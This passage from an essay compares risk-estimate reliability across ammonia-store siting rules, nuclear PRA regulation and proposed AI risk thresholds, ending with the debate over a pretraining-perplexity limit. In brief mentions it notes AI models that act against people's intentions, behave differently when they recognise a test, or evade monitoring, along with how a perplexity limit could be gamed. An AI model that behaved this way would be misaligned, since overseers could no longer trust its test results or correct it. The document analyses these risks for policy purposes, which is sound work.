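An estimate that is too unreliable for one decision can be good enough for another. A regulator can compare it with a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. A safety manager can use it to rank hazards or to find the safeguard that most needs improving. It can also be one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Comparison with a threshold requires the most accuracy, because even a small error can change the decision when the estimate is near the threshold.

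### How far to keep houses from an ammonia store

European planners have to decide how close to a chemical site people may live. Lauridsen and colleagues used the ASSURANCE ammonia store to examine how much that distance depended on which team assessed the site.

A Dutch rule limits the yearly chance that an accident kills a person at a given spot to one in a million near a new site and one in 100,000 near an existing one. A French rule ignores probability. Under it, planners take a conceivable accident and calculate the distances at which the released gas would still kill 1% of people and still cause irreversible injuries.

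| Rule | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Ratio of distances | Ratio of areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, new site | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Dutch, existing site | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 | 110 |
| French, deaths, rupture of a pressurised tank | 570 m | 3,800 m | 6.7 | 44 |
| French, injuries, same accident | 1,510 m | 9,700 m | 6.4 | 41 |
| French, deaths, rupture of a ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 150 | 24,000 |

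The Dutch rule for new sites gave the most consistent distances, even though the teams' estimates of how often a single accident would happen sometimes differed by a factor of thousands. Distance doesn't depend strongly on frequency. In the five teams' results, making the limit ten times stricter moved the line outwards by only 275 to 800 metres, so a team whose frequencies were all ten times too low would misplace the line by a similar amount.

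The remaining disagreement is still large enough to change whether somebody may build. Under the Dutch rule, three teams' results would have forbidden a housing estate one kilometre from a new store, and two would have allowed it. Under the French rule for deaths from a pressurised tank, the six teams would have split evenly. The French rule leaves out probability, so the teams no longer disagreed about frequencies, but they still disagreed about the gas cloud. They disagreed most about the ship's tank, because researchers had not yet settled how ammonia behaves when it spills onto water.

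The Dutch also limit accidents that kill many people. An accident that kills ten may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number killed ranged from 20 to 2,000, so every team found the store well over the limit despite the hundredfold disagreement. The organisers had deliberately invented a dense population nearby. A threshold can therefore work with poor estimates, provided they all fall on the same side of it.

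### Rankings and weak safeguards

Rankings can be right despite larger errors, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the order. The ASSURANCE teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on the order. Errors that affect some hazards more than others can distort it, as in the Kansas update, which put earthquakes far above staff mistakes.

An estimate can also help identify weak safeguards even if its overall frequency is wrong. In the tank example, the alarm and the automatic valve share a sensor, and the tank spills once in 2,000 years. Giving the valve its own sensor would reduce the spill frequency 50-fold, to once in 100,000 years, while halving the operator's mistakes would reduce it by less than 1%. These proportions are the same whether the tank overfills once a year or 100 times a year, so the manager can choose the better improvement without knowing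 the spill frequency.

But the analyst has to know about the shared sensor. An analyst who assumed the safeguards were independent would see no benefit in a second sensor and would expect a better-trained operator to prevent a quarter of all spills. The manager would then pay for training that did almost nothing to prevent spills.

### Why American reactor regulators don't rely on the number alone

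The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1995 to use PRA more widely, but as a complement to its "deterministic" approach of fixed engineering requirements, which apply whatever probability an analyst calculates. The commission's 2020 draft guide for water-cooled reactors, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, repeats that policy.

The Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, on changes to a plant's licence, combines the two. The operator has to comply with existing regulations (or request an exemption), keep several layers of protection, keep sufficient safety margins, show that any increase in risk is small, and monitor the effects of the change. A safety margin is the gap between what a part has to withstand and what it can withstand. For example, a tank wall might be able to take one and a half times the highest expected pressure. A low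 enough estimate meets the risk condition, but the operator still has to meet the others.

Suppose a regulator allowed the hypothetical tank to spill once in 500 years and set no other rules. An operator who treated the safeguards as independent could remove the overflow pipe, calculate one spill in 1,000 years, and pass. Because of the shared sensor, the tank would actually spill about once in 20 years. A rule requiring an overflow pipe would prevent this even if nobody noticed the mistake.

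Fixed rules can make an operator pay for equipment that barely reduces the risk. They can also fail to cover accidents that their writers did not consider, as happened at Three Mile Island. PRA helps with both problems, which is a good reason to use it alongside fixed rules.

The Commission also relies on peer review. Two American engineering societies publish standards for PRA, and qualified reviewers check a plant's assessment against them and record its strengths and weaknesses. This lets the Commission's staff concentrate on the key assumptions and any problems the reviewers raised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a trial guide for other types of reactor, follows the same approach. It also lists regulations that would have suited the Kansas laboratory. A company that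 builds an already approved design must update its PRA for the site and any changes, and operators with the newer combined licences must upgrade theirs every four years.

This review is better at finding departures from good practice than faults in the practice itself. Industry groups developed the process, and reviewers who use the same standard as the analysts may accept the same mistaken assumption about common-cause failures.

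In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five fields they surveyed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine fixed guarantees with probabilities. They want the same for AI but think strong guarantees will be hard to obtain, because nobody designs a neural network part by part. This difficulty applies to rules about how a model behaves, but a rule about its surroundings, such as a ban on open internet access during dangerous tests, would be much easier to write and enforce.

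### Whether AI needs a numerical limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, because it directly specifies how much harm is too much. Safeguards also count toward meeting such a limit. If a company has to accept the limit in advance, it can't decide what is tolerable after seeing the result. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, established risk management also sets the criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis.

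But the estimates may not be accurate enough to show whether a company meets the limit. In the earlier example of three AI safeguards, different assumptions about dependence gave estimates from 0.0125% to 5%. With a limit of 0.5%, the choice of assumption would decide whether the company passes.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is hard to estimate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems a sensible compromise, because people can argue about the estimate before the release of a particular product depends on it. But if the original risk estimate was 100 times too low, the capability threshold will be too lenient for every model judged against it.

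Jackson and colleagues add that a threshold may need an upper bound on the risk, whereas many current AI risk models may give something closer to a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound that exceeds the limit is a good reason to stop, but one that falls below it is little help in judging whether it is safe to continue.

#### Estimates for comparison only

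A more modest proposal is to use estimates only to compare options. A company choosing between two safeguards needs to know which reduces the risk more, and Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds or rough directions may be enough for that.

But ranking options by risk doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough, so somebody still has to judge the total risk. The safest of three ways to release a model may still be too dangerous. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also let the risk grow. If a company accepts every new model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

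#### Safety cases

For a technology with as little history as AI, a safety case has serious advantages over a single number. It can include evidence that doesn't reduce to a probability, such as an explanation of why a model lacks the knowledge to carry out an attack. Its conditions can be explicit, and a critic can challenge one step without rebuilding the whole argument.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually chooses the argument. A team trying to show that its product is safe may look less hard for reasons it isn't. Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every risk or to estimate each one's likelihood and severity, and that their claims are also hard to verify. A persuasive case could therefore leave out the most dangerous scenario.

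Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both recommend using risk models as evidence within a safety case. To build the model, the developer has to list the routes to harm and commit to numbers, which the developer then justifies in the rest of the case. This is probably the best use of current AI risk estimates, but it needs a reviewer who is willing to reject a bad case.

#### The argument against using catastrophe probabilities at all

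In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have no sufficiently similar past events to count, and no well-tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for asteroids. They can only use personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events that have never happened. A government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number would be treating a guess as a measurement.

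The usual reply is that a regulator who refuses to estimate a risk still makes an implicit judgement about it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth the money if the chance without it is above 0.2%. A regulator who rejects it as too expensive has acted as though the chance is lower, even without writing down a figure.

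Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing down 0.2% doesn't help anyone find the true probability. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. The break-even figure helps to identify those policies, so the two positions are closer than they look. If the safeguard cost $1 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%, and there would be far less need to agree on the number.

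Their objection is strong against a law that rests on someone's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. It is much weaker against narrower figures that a company can measure, such as how often a monitor misses a planted attack.

### What the law requires and what companies publish

As of late 2026, the main legal rules require companies to assess the risk but largely let them choose the method. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models commit to modelling and estimating "systemic" risks. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues say that specialists don't agree on which methods qualify.

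California's SB 53 is more specific about the size of the harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk, but the law sets no maximum probability for harm on that scale. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Two companies could therefore comply with all three sets of rules while publishing probability estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, or publishing none.

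AI companies mostly publish figures on capability and conduct. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate risk, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely limited to measuring what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, just as the amount of ammonia in a tank is. More recent figures cover other inputs, but none gives a probability of harm. Google's figures on shortcuts in a training run describe how a model behaved, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

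Outsiders can check only part of this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that the report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another reviewer might have disagreed.

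### A limit on something companies can measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on a measured quantity instead of an estimated risk. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a stage known as pretraining. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower is better for both.

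In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results and argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers stop at a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

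OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

A limit on pre-training perplexity is attractive because nobody has to guess a human error probability or a level of dependence. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such a limit worthwhile, though weaker than other ways to slow AI development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

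The limit could still be gamed. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text so badly that it would stay well within the limit.

Even honest companies could get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 91 on the same passage. If one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Measuring the loss per character of an agreed text would fix this. The ASSURANCE teams' different pipe lengths were a similar problem, and just as easy to fix once noticed.

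#### Anthropic's reply

The harder problem is whether perplexity tracks the danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes them.

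Loss does not measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an overall measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes from the same data that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

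Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit that covered only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He proposed using other measurements too, and Larsen and colleagues report that his list of difficulties includes progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence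 on how much AI speeds up research.

A measured limit resembles the French planning rule. It avoids one argument about probabilities, but somebody still has to decide where to set the limit, and that depends on how likely they think harm is on either side of it. A perplexity limit could work as a simple brake while people improve the estimates, but it can't show that a model just inside it is safe.

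### Rules for carrying out an assessment

If a risk estimate is going to affect a decision, the rules for producing it matter as much as the threshold it is compared with. One option is to have several teams assess the same system separately. Their disagreement would show readers uncertainty that a single team's range usually leaves out.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for using the results. Suppose three teams make independent errors, 72% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, as in Kirwan's test of human error estimates, and the rest are equally likely to be too high or too low. The choice of rule then has a large effect.

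| Result compared with the limit | Chance of passing if the true risk is ten times the limit | Chance of failing if the true risk is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One team's estimate | 14% | 14% |
| Lowest of three | 36% | 0.3% |
| Middle of three | 5% | 5% |
| Highest of three | 0.3% | 36% |

If a company could commission three assessments and submit only the lowest, the test would be much weaker than if a single team did one assessment. The company should therefore have to register each assessment before the work starts and publish every result. The middle estimate is a reasonable default, but the highest is better where a mistake could be catastrophic.

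Teams share handbooks and habits, so their errors would be less independent than assumed in the table. Each team should at least build its own model, because teams that start from one organiser's scenario can't reveal what that scenario leaves out. Three teams would cost only $30,000 at SaferAI's price of $10,000 per scenario, and they could work at the same time.

Publishing the assumptions would help readers understand why the teams disagree. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend reporting assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace and evaluate them, and defining the worst accidents very precisely. They admit that a complete list of assumptions is difficult to produce, but even a partial one would have revealed the different pipe lengths and hours of use behind the 20,000-fold gap for one pipe. AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than the operator of an ammonia store,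 since a detailed account of an attack could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure. For example, a regulator might see everything, while the public sees the structure of the model, the main inputs and the reasons for any gaps.

A regulator could decide before the work begins which sensitivity tests to require, so that analysts don't test only the assumptions they already doubt. For an AI system, analysts might have to recalculate the risk assuming that human reviewers miss ten times as many mistakes, that the dependence between safeguards is high instead of zero, and that the model misbehaves more often in use than in tests. They should make these changes one at a time and then together.

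Jackson and colleagues warn that conclusions can shift significantly across plausible inputs, so many AI estimates would probably fail such tests. A failure would mean that the estimate can't justify passing the system and that the company needs better evidence or stronger safeguards, but it wouldn't prove that the system is dangerous. The tests can't cover a hazard that nobody has listed. A regulator who demanded a pass under every extreme combination of inputs would forbid almost everything.

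All of these rules work only if someone outside the company can enforce them. The Kansas reviews had unusual force because Congress had tied the construction money to the first review and the reviewers could publish their criticisms.

Reviews of AI companies have begun to have some of these features. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have, and to let them report incidents. That would be a considerable improvement, but a company that offers access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and the evaluators would have no power to stop a release. A regulator could require the access by law, let reviewers see evidence that competitors can't, and delay the release until the company has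 answered the reviewers' most serious objections.
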